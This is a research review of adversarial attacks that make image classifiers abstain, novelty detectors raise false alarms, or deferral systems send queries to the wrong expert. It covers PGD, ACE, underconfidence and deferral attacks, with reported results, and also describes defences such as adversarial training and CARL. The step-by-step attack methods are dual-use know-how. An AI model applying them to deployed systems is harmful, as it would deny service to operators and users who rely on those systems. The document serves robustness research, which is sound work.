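# Adversarial inputs that force classifiers to abstain and novelty detectors to raise false alarms

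## How classifiers decline to answer, and what an attacker gains by making them

Many classifiers can decline to answer when an input looks doubtful. A car's sign-reading system, for example, may pass each camera image through an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, and name the sign only if the detector accepts the image. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker could exploit this by changing the pixels in an image of a stop sign too slightly for a person to notice. The detector rejects the altered image as unknown, so the classifier does not name the sign, and the car does not act on a sign it would otherwise have read correctly.

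A forced abstention is a rejection that an attacker causes on an input the system would otherwise answer correctly. If an OOD detector causes the rejection, as with the stop sign, it is a forced false alarm. The harm depends on the fallback, which is whatever handles an input after the system abstains (a person, a simpler model, a halt). The stop sign is a drawing in a paper, and nobody tried it on a road. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) also gives a reason for caution about such scenarios. Stop signs blow over in the wind, and some junctions that should have one don't, so a car must already be safe when it finds no stop sign.

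### Answering above a threshold

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces classifiers that can abstain to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. It defines a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The predictor f gives a label to any input, and the selection function g determines whether the system returns that label or abstains ("abstain" and "reject" mean the same thing). In practice, g usually compares a confidence score for the input with a rejection threshold θ, and the system answers if the score reaches θ.

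The most common confidence score uses a neural classifier's ordinary output, which is one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The largest of these is the confidence score.

Two quantities describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs that it answers, so a mistake on a rejected input does not count. Take ten inputs, sorted by confidence score, with seven correct labels and three wrong ones:

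| Input | Confidence score | Label from f | Coverage if θ equals this score | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | correct | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | correct | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | correct | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.91 | correct | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.88 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.84 | correct | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.76 | correct | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.65 | correct | 80% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.58 | wrong | 90% | 22.2% |
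| 10 | 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. With θ at 0.60, the system answers eight inputs and gets one wrong, while at 0.90 it answers four and gets none wrong. The system is confident in its wrong answer on input 5, and any threshold high enough to reject that answer also rejects the correct answers on inputs 6, 7 and 8.

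Now suppose an attacker alters inputs 6, 7 and 8 so that each keeps its correct label but scores only 0.55. With θ at 0.60, coverage drops from 80% to 50%. The attacker has caused no new mistakes, but selective risk rises from 12.5% to 20% because the one wrong answer is now among five accepted answers instead of eight. The accuracy of f over all ten inputs is 70% before and after, so an operator who watches only accuracy will not notice the attack. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) illustrates this danger with a lender that monitors its model's accuracy for signs of attack.

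Without an attacker, a classifier can greatly reduce its error rate by declining to answer on some inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a network that is about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When it rejects the fifth of the images on which it is least confident, its error rate on the rest is about 0.5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, chose the threshold so that the selective risk would stay under a stated limit with 99.9% probability. For a limit of 1% on CIFAR-10, their system answered 78.6% of the test images and erred on 0.92% of those. This guarantee does not cover an attacker's inputs, because it assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold.

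*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes between setting a maximum selective risk and maximising coverage, and setting a minimum coverage and minimising risk. Forced abstention directly undermines a coverage target, and the ten-input example suggests it can also make the classifier miss a risk target. El-Yaniv and Wiener show a limit to caution by proving that, for some data distributions, a linear classifier that must never err has to reject every input.

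Which inputs a classifier declines to answer depends on how its confidence score ranks them. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on the same classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the classifier answered 60% of inputs, its error rate on those inputs was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with a score that measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. Rabanser (2025) adds in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration, the usual repair for misleading confidence values, cannot by itself fix ranking errors. An attacker can cause abstentions by disrupting the ranking without changing the labels.

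### Scoring how familiar an input looks

An OOD detector also thresholds a score, but its score is meant to indicate whether the input is in-distribution, meaning similar to the data the model was trained on. Four such scores recur in the literature.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest softmax output, described above. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned that the number means little on its own. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

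ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax, and it changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the score. With suitable settings, these steps push the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images further apart.

The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), measures how far an input's features inside the network lie from the nearest class centre. The method fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class and adjusts the distance for their spread.

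The energy score combines all the logits f₁, …, f_K into one number, E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)/T), where T is again a temperature. Low energy indicates a familiar input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) argue in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that the score keeps information the softmax discards. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number get almost the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Newer detectors build on the energy score. *TriScore* (2026), for example, computes it after subtracting each class's average logit.

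Designers commonly set the detector's threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. The other 5% trigger false alarms even without an attacker, and any false alarms an attacker forces add to these.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. For example, if two in-distribution images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 75%. If an attacker lowers the in-distribution scores to 0.5 and 0.2, only one pair is in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 25%.

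A value below 50% therefore means that the ranking has reversed, and the detector usually scores foreign inputs as more familiar than known ones. Flipping the sign of the score would turn 25% into 75%. However, the original ranking still holds for unaltered inputs, and the defender does not know which inputs those are.

### Small changes that move a score

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model go wrong. The perturbation budget ε limits its size, and for images ε is usually the most that any single pixel may change. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255. When they are rescaled to between 0 and 1, a budget of 1/255 lets each pixel change by up to one brightness step, and a budget of 8/255 by up to eight.

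Random changes of that size do little. The attacker gets much further with the gradient, which tells for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise some chosen quantity J, normally the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method, and Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, set it out as a repeated step:

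x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t)) )

Each round moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises J. The projection Π then brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit.

To force an abstention, the attacker keeps this procedure but changes the goal. Against softmax-based detectors, Chen and colleagues used each step to push the output towards equal probability for every class, which lowers the maximum. They tried the attack on photographs of traffic signs, with ten steps and a budget of 1/255, and also altered the foreign images to look familiar. The AUROC of MSP fell from 98% to 73%. At a threshold that passed 95% of the signs, the share of foreign images let through rose from about 1% to 98%. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 92% to 10%.

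Those figures combine forced false alarms with out-of-distribution images that the detector misses. Azizmalayeri and colleagues separated the two. When they altered only the in-distribution images, with a budget of 8/255, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector built on a large vision network fell from 99.5% to 13.6%. Forcing false alarms is therefore enough to reverse a nearly perfect ranking.

The main defence is adversarial training. Instead of fitting the model to the training images as they are, the designer fits it to the worst version of each image within the budget:

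min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, not the threshold. δ is the perturbation, y is the correct label and L is the training loss. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. Training this way lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, lets the designer adjust how much clean accuracy to give up for stability. Its loss has one term for the error on the clean image and another for how far an attacker can shift the output probabilities by perturbing the image within the budget. A weight between the terms sets the tradeoff. Because the second term compares whole sets of probabilities, a perturbation that lowers confidence in the label without changing it also adds to the loss.

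Adversarial training that protects a classifier's labels may not protect its novelty detector from false alarms. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the MSP detector of a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the same budget and again altering only the in-distribution images. The AUROC fell from 73.5% to 46.2%, slightly worse than chance.

All these attacks are white-box: the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither. In Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box version, the attacker can only query the model for its predicted labels, and computes the perturbation on a group of other models in the hope that it also works on the target. Such perturbations often work only partially. Azizmalayeri and colleagues built an adversarially trained detector with an AUROC of 94.3% on clean images. Altering in-distribution images using the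 detector's own gradients reduced the AUROC to 83.7%, while perturbations computed on seven other models left it between 89.4% and 93.0%. But the perturbations from other models came from a simpler one-step attack, so the gap is not all due to the difference in access.

### A wrong answer accepted, or a correct answer withheld

An attacker may want a system to accept a wrong answer or to withhold a correct one. A drawing by Chen and colleagues illustrates the first goal with a mailbox, altered so that the detector classifies it as familiar and the classifier labels it a stop sign. It illustrates the second with an actual stop sign, which the detector rejects as unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), distinguishes both attacks from the ordinary adversarial example, which targets the classifier's label and ignores the detector. Research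 began with the first kind of attack. Chen and colleagues cite five earlier papers on worst-case out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, all mainly about unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar. They believed they were the first to consider familiar inputs that a detector falsely rejects.

A designer may raise the rejection threshold to make it harder for an attacker to get a wrong answer accepted, since the score then has further to climb. But a higher threshold also makes it easier to force the classifier to abstain. In the ten-input example, input 7 has a score of 0.76. To force a rejection, an attacker has to lower that score by more than 0.16 when θ is 0.60, but by just over 0.01 when θ is 0.75. The discussion below focuses on withheld correct answers and covers accepted wrong ones where a defence has to deal with both.

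Attacks can happen at test time or during training. In a test-time attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model, as with the stop sign. In a training-time attack, someone, possibly the model's owner, tampers with the training data or procedure so that the finished model abstains where the attacker wants it to. Rabanser shows that a model can carry artificial uncertainty that denies service to chosen inputs while overall accuracy stays high. Similar tampering can target systems that rely on a certifier, an algorithm that tries to prove that no change within a given budget alters a prediction, and that abstain when it finds no proof. An input rejected because of such tampering may be ordinary, in which case inspecting it for perturbations will reveal no changes.

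## Lowering a classifier's confidence in its correct answers

An attacker usually needs a smaller change to make a selective classifier abstain than to make it answer wrongly, because the altered input has to cross the low-confidence region, where the classifier abstains, before it can produce a wrong answer.

### Why an abstention costs less than an error

A two-class linear classifier with a reject option computes a score z = w·x + b from an input x. Its confidence score is |z|, and it abstains when |z| is below a rejection threshold τ. Otherwise, it answers with one class when z is positive and the other when z is negative.

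Suppose the positive class is correct and z is above τ, so the classifier answers correctly. The attacker may change each input value by up to ε. To lower z as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative one. Each change takes ε|wᵢ| off the score. The total drop is therefore εW, where W is the sum of the absolute weights, also known as their L1 norm. Setting this drop equal to the distance the score has to fall gives the budget for each goal:

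| Attacker's goal | z has to fall to | Budget ε | With z = 3, τ = 1, W = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | τ | (z − τ)/W | 0.02 |
| Wrong answer, no reject option | 0 | z/W | 0.03 |
| Wrong answer that the classifier accepts | −τ | (z + τ)/W | 0.04 |

For pixel values between 0 and 1, these budgets are about 5, 8 and 10 brightness steps out of 255. Each input value contributes very little, but a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 of them, so weights that average only 0.033 in absolute value bring W to about 100.

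The budgets for an abstention and for an accepted error always sum to 2z/W, which is 0.06 here, so raising τ lowers the first by exactly as much as it raises the second. To raise both budgets, the designer has to make the score harder to move, with a larger z or a smaller W.

Deep networks are not linear, but an attacker can treat them as linear near a given input by using the gradient of the confidence score in place of the weights. When the softmax is saturated, this approximation can overestimate how large a perturbation the attacker needs. For a two-class network with 99.9% confidence and a rejection threshold of 90%, extrapolating from the softmax's slope at that point gives a required reduction of about 99 in the gap between the two logits. The gap only has to shrink by 4.7, because the slope steepens as confidence falls. The approximation can also underestimate the perturbation needed,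 because the gradient at the original image may no longer point towards lower confidence a few steps away. A larger step can then reduce confidence less than a smaller one.

One part of the linear result carries over to deep networks. If a classifier abstains whenever its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold set above 50%, forcing an abstention never takes a larger budget than changing the label. Suppose an altered image within the budget gets a different label. Somewhere on the straight line between that image and the original, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can exceed 50%. The classifier rejects the image at that point, which is no further from the original than the mislabelled image. The argument does not hold for thresholds below 50%, which may suit a classifier with a thousand classes, or for systems whose confidence score is separate from the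 class probabilities.

### Reversing the order of the confidence scores

The attack that Galil and El-Yaniv published in 2021, Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), makes a classifier less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Query the target model for its label.
2. Compute the gradient of the confidence in that label with respect to the pixels, and keep only the sign for each pixel. The black-box version does this on other models.
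3. If the label is correct, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it.
4. Query the target again. If the label is the same as before, keep the altered image.
5. If the label has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If no step size works, leave the image as it was.

The checks in steps 4 and 5 keep the model's accuracy unchanged, and they often make the attack use less than its full budget. With a nominal ε of 0.005, the average step against EfficientNetB0, a compact image classifier, was about 0.0026.

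Galil and El-Yaniv measure the damage with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, and report it multiplied by 1,000. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the white-box attack with ε = 0.005 raised EfficientNetB0's AURC from 69.1 to 553.3, while its accuracy stayed at 77.67%. The average selective risk rose from about 7% to 55%. If a user had accepted only the fifth of the attacked model's answers with the highest confidence, almost all of them would have been wrong.

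If the model ranked its answers at random, the selective risk would equal the overall error rate of 22.3% at every coverage, giving an AURC of about 223. If it ranked every wrong answer above every correct one, the risk would be 100% up to a coverage of 22.3% and then fall gradually, giving an AURC of about 558. The attack came within 1% of that worst case with changes of little more than one brightness step per pixel.

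The table gives the AURC for other models, confidence scores and levels of access. Monte Carlo dropout (MC-dropout) bases its confidence score on the average of 30 runs with random parts of the network switched off.

| Target and confidence score | Attacker's access | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0, softmax | white-box | 69.1 | 291.5 | 553.3 | – |
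| EfficientNetB0, softmax | black-box | 69.1 | 78.8 | 185.1 | 300.9 |
| ResNet50, softmax | white-box | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 | – |
| ResNet50, softmax | black-box | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | white-box | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 | – |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | black-box, via other ResNet50s | 63.8 | 82.7 | 279.1 | 381.0 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | black-box, via other architectures | 63.8 | 74.6 | 182.1 | 290.8 |
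| MobileNetV2, softmax | black-box | 89.7 | 104.3 | 236.9 | 317.8 |
| MobileNetV2, MC-dropout | black-box | 94.5 | 104.4 | 212.6 | 275.2 |

At the smallest budget in the table, ε = 0.0005, each pixel changes by about an eighth of a brightness step. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round away that change, so the attacker would have to alter the values as they enter the network rather than the image file.

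Black-box attacks do less damage than white-box attacks at the same budget, but the damage is still meaningful. The attacker computed the gradients on ten ResNet50 networks, which explains why the attack did the most damage when the target was another ResNet50. Against EfficientNetB0, the black-box attack needed a budget of 0.05, about 13 brightness steps, to make the ranking worse than random.

Averaging over an ensemble helps against very small changes. With white-box access and ε = 0.0005, an ensemble of five ResNet50s had an AURC of 154.8, compared with 269.0 for a single one. At ε = 0.005 the gap had almost disappeared. Similarly, an adversarially trained EfficientNetB0 had an AURC of 144.7 at ε = 0.0005, about half that of the ordinary version, but at ε = 0.005 its AURC was 569.9, slightly worse than the ordinary version's.

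Switching to a different confidence score gives little protection, because an attack on the softmax carries over. Galil and El-Yaniv tried two white-box attacks on MobileNetV2 with MC-dropout at ε = 0.005. The AURC reached 587.6 when they attacked the dropout score directly, and 622.9 when they lowered or raised the softmax score from a single pass without dropout. An attacker may therefore not need to know which score the system uses.

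They found the same with SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output, the selection head, trained to determine which inputs to answer. A version built on the VGG16 architecture answered 77.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, with an error rate on those images (selective risk) of 0.67%. With ε = 0.005, selective risk rose to 7.72% when the attack used the gradient of the selection head, and to 8.29% when it used the softmax. The network mislabels 6.46% of all the test images. If all of those errors were among the accepted 77.8%, selective risk would be 8.30%. The softmax attack therefore got nearly every mislabeled image accepted, and the network would have had a lower error rate if it had answered every image.

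These experiments also show that larger steps can do less damage. For MobileNetV2 with a score based on variance between dropout passes, a white-box attack on the softmax raised the AURC from 120.4 to 624.3 at ε = 0.005, but only to 444.9 at ε = 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that overly large steps throw some images off course, and suggest taking many small steps instead, as in PGD.

ACE needs the true labels because it lowers the model's confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks and suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels instead. An attacker who only wants abstentions doesn't need true labels and can lower confidence in whatever label the model gives. If the model is right 78% of the time, about a fifth of the attacked inputs would be ones it got wrong, and making it abstain on those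 helps the defender.

Another limit is that the AURC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not on how many correct inputs fall below a threshold the operator fixed in advance. Suppose an attacker halves all ten scores in the example from the previous section. The risk-coverage curve stays the same because the order does, but the highest score is now 0.495, so a system with a threshold of 0.60 abstains on every input. An attacker could also reverse the order of the scores while keeping them all above the threshold, which could change the curve without causing any abstentions. The SelectiveNet results have the same gap, because they compare selective risk at the coverage the network had before the attack. The attack causes more errors if the operator keeps resetting the threshold to hold coverage steady, and more abstentions if the threshold stays fixed. ACE's main results do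 not include the number of these abstentions.

### Attacks that only lower confidence

An attack aimed purely at abstention is simpler than ACE. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, describe one as part of a family of attacks that distort confidence without changing labels. Let k be the label that the model gives to the clean image, right or wrong. Their underconfidence attack minimises

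p_k − max over j ≠ k of p_j

on the condition that k stays the model's answer. The quantity is the lead of the top class over the runner-up, and the attack shrinks it towards zero. No true label appears in the formula.

The white-box version uses PGD. The black-box version uses Square Attack, a method of random search. It proposes random changes within the budget, and keeps one only if the lead shrinks and the label survives. Unlike black-box ACE, this requires seeing the model's probabilities. The black-box version gave these results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on a German traffic-sign benchmark:

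| Data | Network | Accuracy, before and after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 88.1% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 74 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision Transformer | 93.5% | 88.2% | 40.4% | 119 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet | 97.2% | 98.0% | 59.1% | 198 |
| Traffic signs | Vision Transformer | 94.7% | 92.2% | 49.8% | 170 |

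Averages like these set bounds on how often a classifier abstains. With a rejection threshold of 90%, the ResNet on traffic signs would abstain on at most 20% of signs before the attack, because a larger share below the threshold would bring its average confidence under 98%. After the attack, the average is 59.1%, so at most 66% of signs can score 90% or higher, and the ResNet would abstain on at least 34%. The real share is probably much higher, but it cannot be determined from the published averages alone.

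Lowering confidence also takes fewer queries than raising it. Obadinma and colleagues took images on which the model was about 90% confident and counted the queries needed to move that confidence by ten points. For the ResNet on traffic signs, lowering took 12 queries on average and raising took 99. For the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, the averages were 20 and 884. Part of this difference comes from the softmax. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% changes the gap between the logits by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.4. When the attacks started from 80%, where the softmax is less saturated, the difference in queries was smaller (9 and 19 for the ResNet on traffic signs).

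Adversarial-example detectors often miss these changes. One detector, local intrinsic dimensionality, examines how an input's neighbours are arranged inside the network. On CIFAR-100, its area under the curve was 90.1% for the ordinary Square Attack, which changes labels, but 54.2% for the underconfidence version, which is close to guessing. The score of a Mahalanobis detector fell less, from 99.8% to 90.2%. The white-box attack on traffic signs was easier to detect, with all three tested detectors scoring above 88%.

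Image changes made with white-box access to a Vision Transformer also lowered a ResNet's average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 91.6% to 72.9%. The confidence of the two networks' averaged outputs also fell, from 92.0% to 63.7%.

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) has nearly the same goal, but its loss combines the usual penalty for a wrong label with a term for confidence, so the attack searches for an image that the model classifies correctly with as little confidence as possible. The attack requires the true label, which suits the paper's purpose of making such images for training.

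### Models that estimate their own uncertainty

Designers who distrust the softmax can choose a model that represents its uncertainty explicitly, such as a Bayesian model, which averages its predictions over many plausible settings of its parameters. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) shows how to attack such a model's uncertainty directly, although some researchers have suggested that the averaging makes it naturally resistant to attack. The attacker chooses a target value for some quantity that the model predicts, such as its entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. At each step, the attacker draws samples from the model to estimate how the quantity depends on the input, then changes the input, within the budget, to bring the quantity closer to the target. In a second version, the attacker specifies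 a whole target distribution, such as a flat one that would make the model look undecided. Arce and colleagues note that, unlike ACE, neither version needs the true label.

Dirichlet-based models output a distribution over sets of class probabilities, rather than the single set that an ordinary classifier outputs. A narrower distribution indicates more evidence for the model's answer. The distribution's width, measured as differential entropy, serves as the uncertainty score. These models need only one pass through the network, so they require less computation than ensembles or MC-dropout.

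Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four such models in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. They used PGD to raise the differential entropy of CIFAR-10 images, so that familiar images would look unfamiliar, and left the truly unfamiliar images (photographs of house numbers) unchanged. They limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel. A length of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about two brightness steps.

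Separation was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% when separation is perfect and, like the AURC, depends only on the order of the scores. For PostNet, the area fell from 81.8% without an attack to 47.2% at a length of 0.2 and 22.4% at 0.5. Two of the other models started at 80.3% and 82.8% and fell to 21.7% and 28.9% at 0.5. The fourth, PriorNet, separated the two kinds of image poorly even without an attack (54.4%) and fell to 17.9%.

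Kopetzki and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust. For this test, they fixed a threshold on validation data and certified how many unaltered images would stay on the correct side of it under small changes. At one noise setting, they could certify 97.8% of the familiar images and none of the foreign ones for the ordinary PriorNet. After training the model on the uncertainty attack, they could certify none of the familiar images and all the foreign ones. Training with random noise gave less lopsided results for the other three models, but no setting protected both kinds of image equally well.

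### Sending queries to the wrong expert

Some systems hand a doubtful input to an expert instead of abstaining. In learning to defer, a component called the rejector scores each agent for the input and passes the input to the agent with the highest score. The agents are the main model and a set of experts, who may be people or other models. A hospital might let a model handle routine scans and send unusual ones to specialists.

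Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attack only the rejector, which assigns each input to an agent. Their untargeted attack perturbs the input so that it goes to an agent other than the best one. Their targeted attack sends it to an agent the attacker chooses. They suggest that if a system pays its experts per query, someone with a stake in one of them could steer extra work there for profit. An attacker could also overload an expert with queries that the model should have handled.

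Montreuil and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-100 with a main model and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on the categories assigned to it, and the third expert had only a few categories. The table gives the whole system's accuracy with an existing deferral method and with SARD, a rejector they trained to withstand the attacks.

| Attack | Existing method | SARD |
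|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Towards expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Towards expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Towards expert 3 (weak) | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The existing method's performance dropped most when the attacker sent queries to the weak expert. On Pascal VOC, a benchmark for finding objects in photographs, the untargeted attack cut average precision from 44.4 to 9.7.

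These figures measure wrong answers, not the burden on the experts. If the attacker redirected every query to an expert who is always right, accuracy would rise to 100% under attack, even though the model would no longer save anyone any work. Measuring that harm would require counting the redirected queries, but Montreuil and colleagues report only the system's performance.

### Abstentions at a threshold fixed in advance

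*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of forced abstention. It presents a monitor for AI agents that schedule industrial repairs. A model uses an engine's sensor readings to estimate how many more cycles the engine can run before it fails. The monitor compares each estimate with earlier ones for the same engine, since the number of remaining cycles cannot rise and can fall by at most one with each cycle run. If an estimate departs from this pattern by more than a threshold, the monitor abstains and passes the decision to a human planner.

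The monitor's designers set the threshold beforehand on clean data, aiming to escalate at most 5% of an unattacked engine's readings on average. On simulated aircraft engines, the monitor escalated 2.7% of unattacked readings. The designers also treat forced abstention as an attacker's goal in its own right, and found that an attacker could force an escalation on 96.1% of queries, or 98.8% when the monitor used fewer past estimates. They put the cost of an escalation at $45, for half an hour of a planner's time, so the attack raises the cost of escalations from about $1.20 to $43 per decision.

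Other detectors in the same study also abstained at high rates, although the attacker was not trying to make them. The attack applied one fixed perturbation to every reading, which shifted the estimate of remaining life by 65 cycles on average. A Mahalanobis detector rejected all the attacked readings and 1.9% of the clean ones. A detector that abstains when the model's uncertainty interval is too wide rejected 61.8% of the attacked readings and 5.0% of the clean ones. Arunkumar and colleagues rightly count these rejections as successful detections, because the attack had made the estimates wrong. But the planner still has to handle every rejected reading that the system would have handled correctly without the attack. Rejecting inputs altered by ACE or the underconfidence attacks is harder to justify, because the classifier still labels them correctly.

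The monitor has the same trade-off as the linear classifier. It abstains exactly when the attacker shifts an estimate by more than the engine's normal leeway plus the threshold. For the version with the shorter history, raising the target escalation rate on clean readings from 5% to 20% lowered the threshold from 18.2 to 10.8 cycles, so an attacker could force an escalation with a shift 7.4 cycles smaller. But it also reduced the share of healthy readings on which an attacker who stays below the threshold could trigger needless maintenance, from 86.8% to 77.5%.

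A forced abstention may also affect later readings. The monitor leaves rejected readings out of its history, so it compares the next ones with older estimates. Even without an attacker, one rejection sometimes started a run of them. Before the designers corrected the threshold for this, the shorter-history version escalated 14.0% of clean readings instead of the intended 5%. An attacker might exploit the same effect by altering one reading so that the monitor also rejects several unaltered ones after it, though Arunkumar and colleagues do not report these later rejections separately in their published rates.

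## Training selective classifiers when rejection has a price

Training reduces only the failures that the loss function penalizes, so the designer of a selective classifier meant to withstand attack first has to decide what counts as a failure. Most research on adversarial robustness with a reject option penalizes wrong answers on inputs the classifier accepts, but not rejections of altered inputs. A classifier can do very well by that standard and still be easy to force into abstaining.

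### A measure that leaves out forced abstentions

The usual measure is robust error with detection. Write ⊥ for a rejection. An input x with correct label y counts as an error if at least one of these holds:

- f(x) ≠ y, so the classifier mislabels or rejects the unaltered input.
- f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥ for some altered input x′ within the budget ε, so an attacker can get a wrong label accepted.

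Robust error with detection is the share of inputs that count as errors. Rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error, but rejecting an altered one never does, however small the change. A classifier could therefore label every unaltered test image correctly, reject any altered version, and have a robust error with detection of zero, even though anyone could make it abstain by changing a single pixel.

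There is a case for this choice. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, argue that in many applications a wrong answer under attack does far more harm than no answer. A diagnostic model that suspects an attack can ask for further tests, and a car that can't identify an object can avoid it, stop, or hand over to a person. Abstaining is also easier than answering, because the model only has to notice that it is uncertain. They therefore propose to minimise

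R(f) = R_nat(f) + λ · R_adv(f)

where R_nat is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier mislabels or rejects, and R_adv is the share on which an attacker can get a wrong label accepted. A classifier that rejects everything has an R_adv of zero but an R_nat of 100%, and the weight λ determines how far the designer moves in that direction.

Their simpler method takes an adversarially trained classifier and rejects every input within a distance γ of its decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. If an input lies on the correct side at a distance m from the boundary, an attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted has to move it across the boundary and γ beyond, a distance of at least m + γ. Forcing a rejection takes only m − γ. The two distances add up to 2m whatever γ is, and their sum was also fixed for the linear classifier in the previous section.

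Laidlaw and Feizi's theorem bounds this method's accepted errors under attack. Let F(r) be the share of inputs whose distance to the boundary is less than r, where mislabelled inputs have negative distances. Then R_nat = F(γ) and R_adv ≤ F(ε − γ), so a larger γ reduces accepted errors but worsens clean performance. By the same reasoning, an attacker can prevent a correct answer on a share F(ε + γ) of inputs. This share grows with γ, but the objective does not include it.

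Their CIFAR-10 results give an idea of its size. The classifier answered 62.9% of unaltered images correctly with γ = 4/255, and 49.7% with γ = 8/255. The images that it still answered correctly at the larger setting are the ones more than eight brightness steps from the boundary. So if γ is 4/255 and the attacker also has a budget of 4/255, only those 49.7% are safe. The attacker can force an abstention on the other 13.2%, about a fifth of the images that the classifier would otherwise get right, without adding anything to R_adv. (This assumes that the classifier measures distances exactly. In practice it runs PGD on each input and rejects the input if the label changes.)

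Laidlaw and Feizi's main method, CARL, gives the network an extra "abstain" class and trains it jointly with the others. One version of its loss for an altered image is −log(p_y + p_a), where p_y is the probability of the correct label and p_a that of abstaining. This loss is low if either probability is high, so it does not penalize abstaining on an altered image that the network could label correctly. Reducing R_adv to about 12% at a budget of 8/255 required rejecting nearly half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images (47.7% for the distance rule and 46.5% for CARL). All six attacks in the evaluation were aimed at causing errors that the classifier would not reject.

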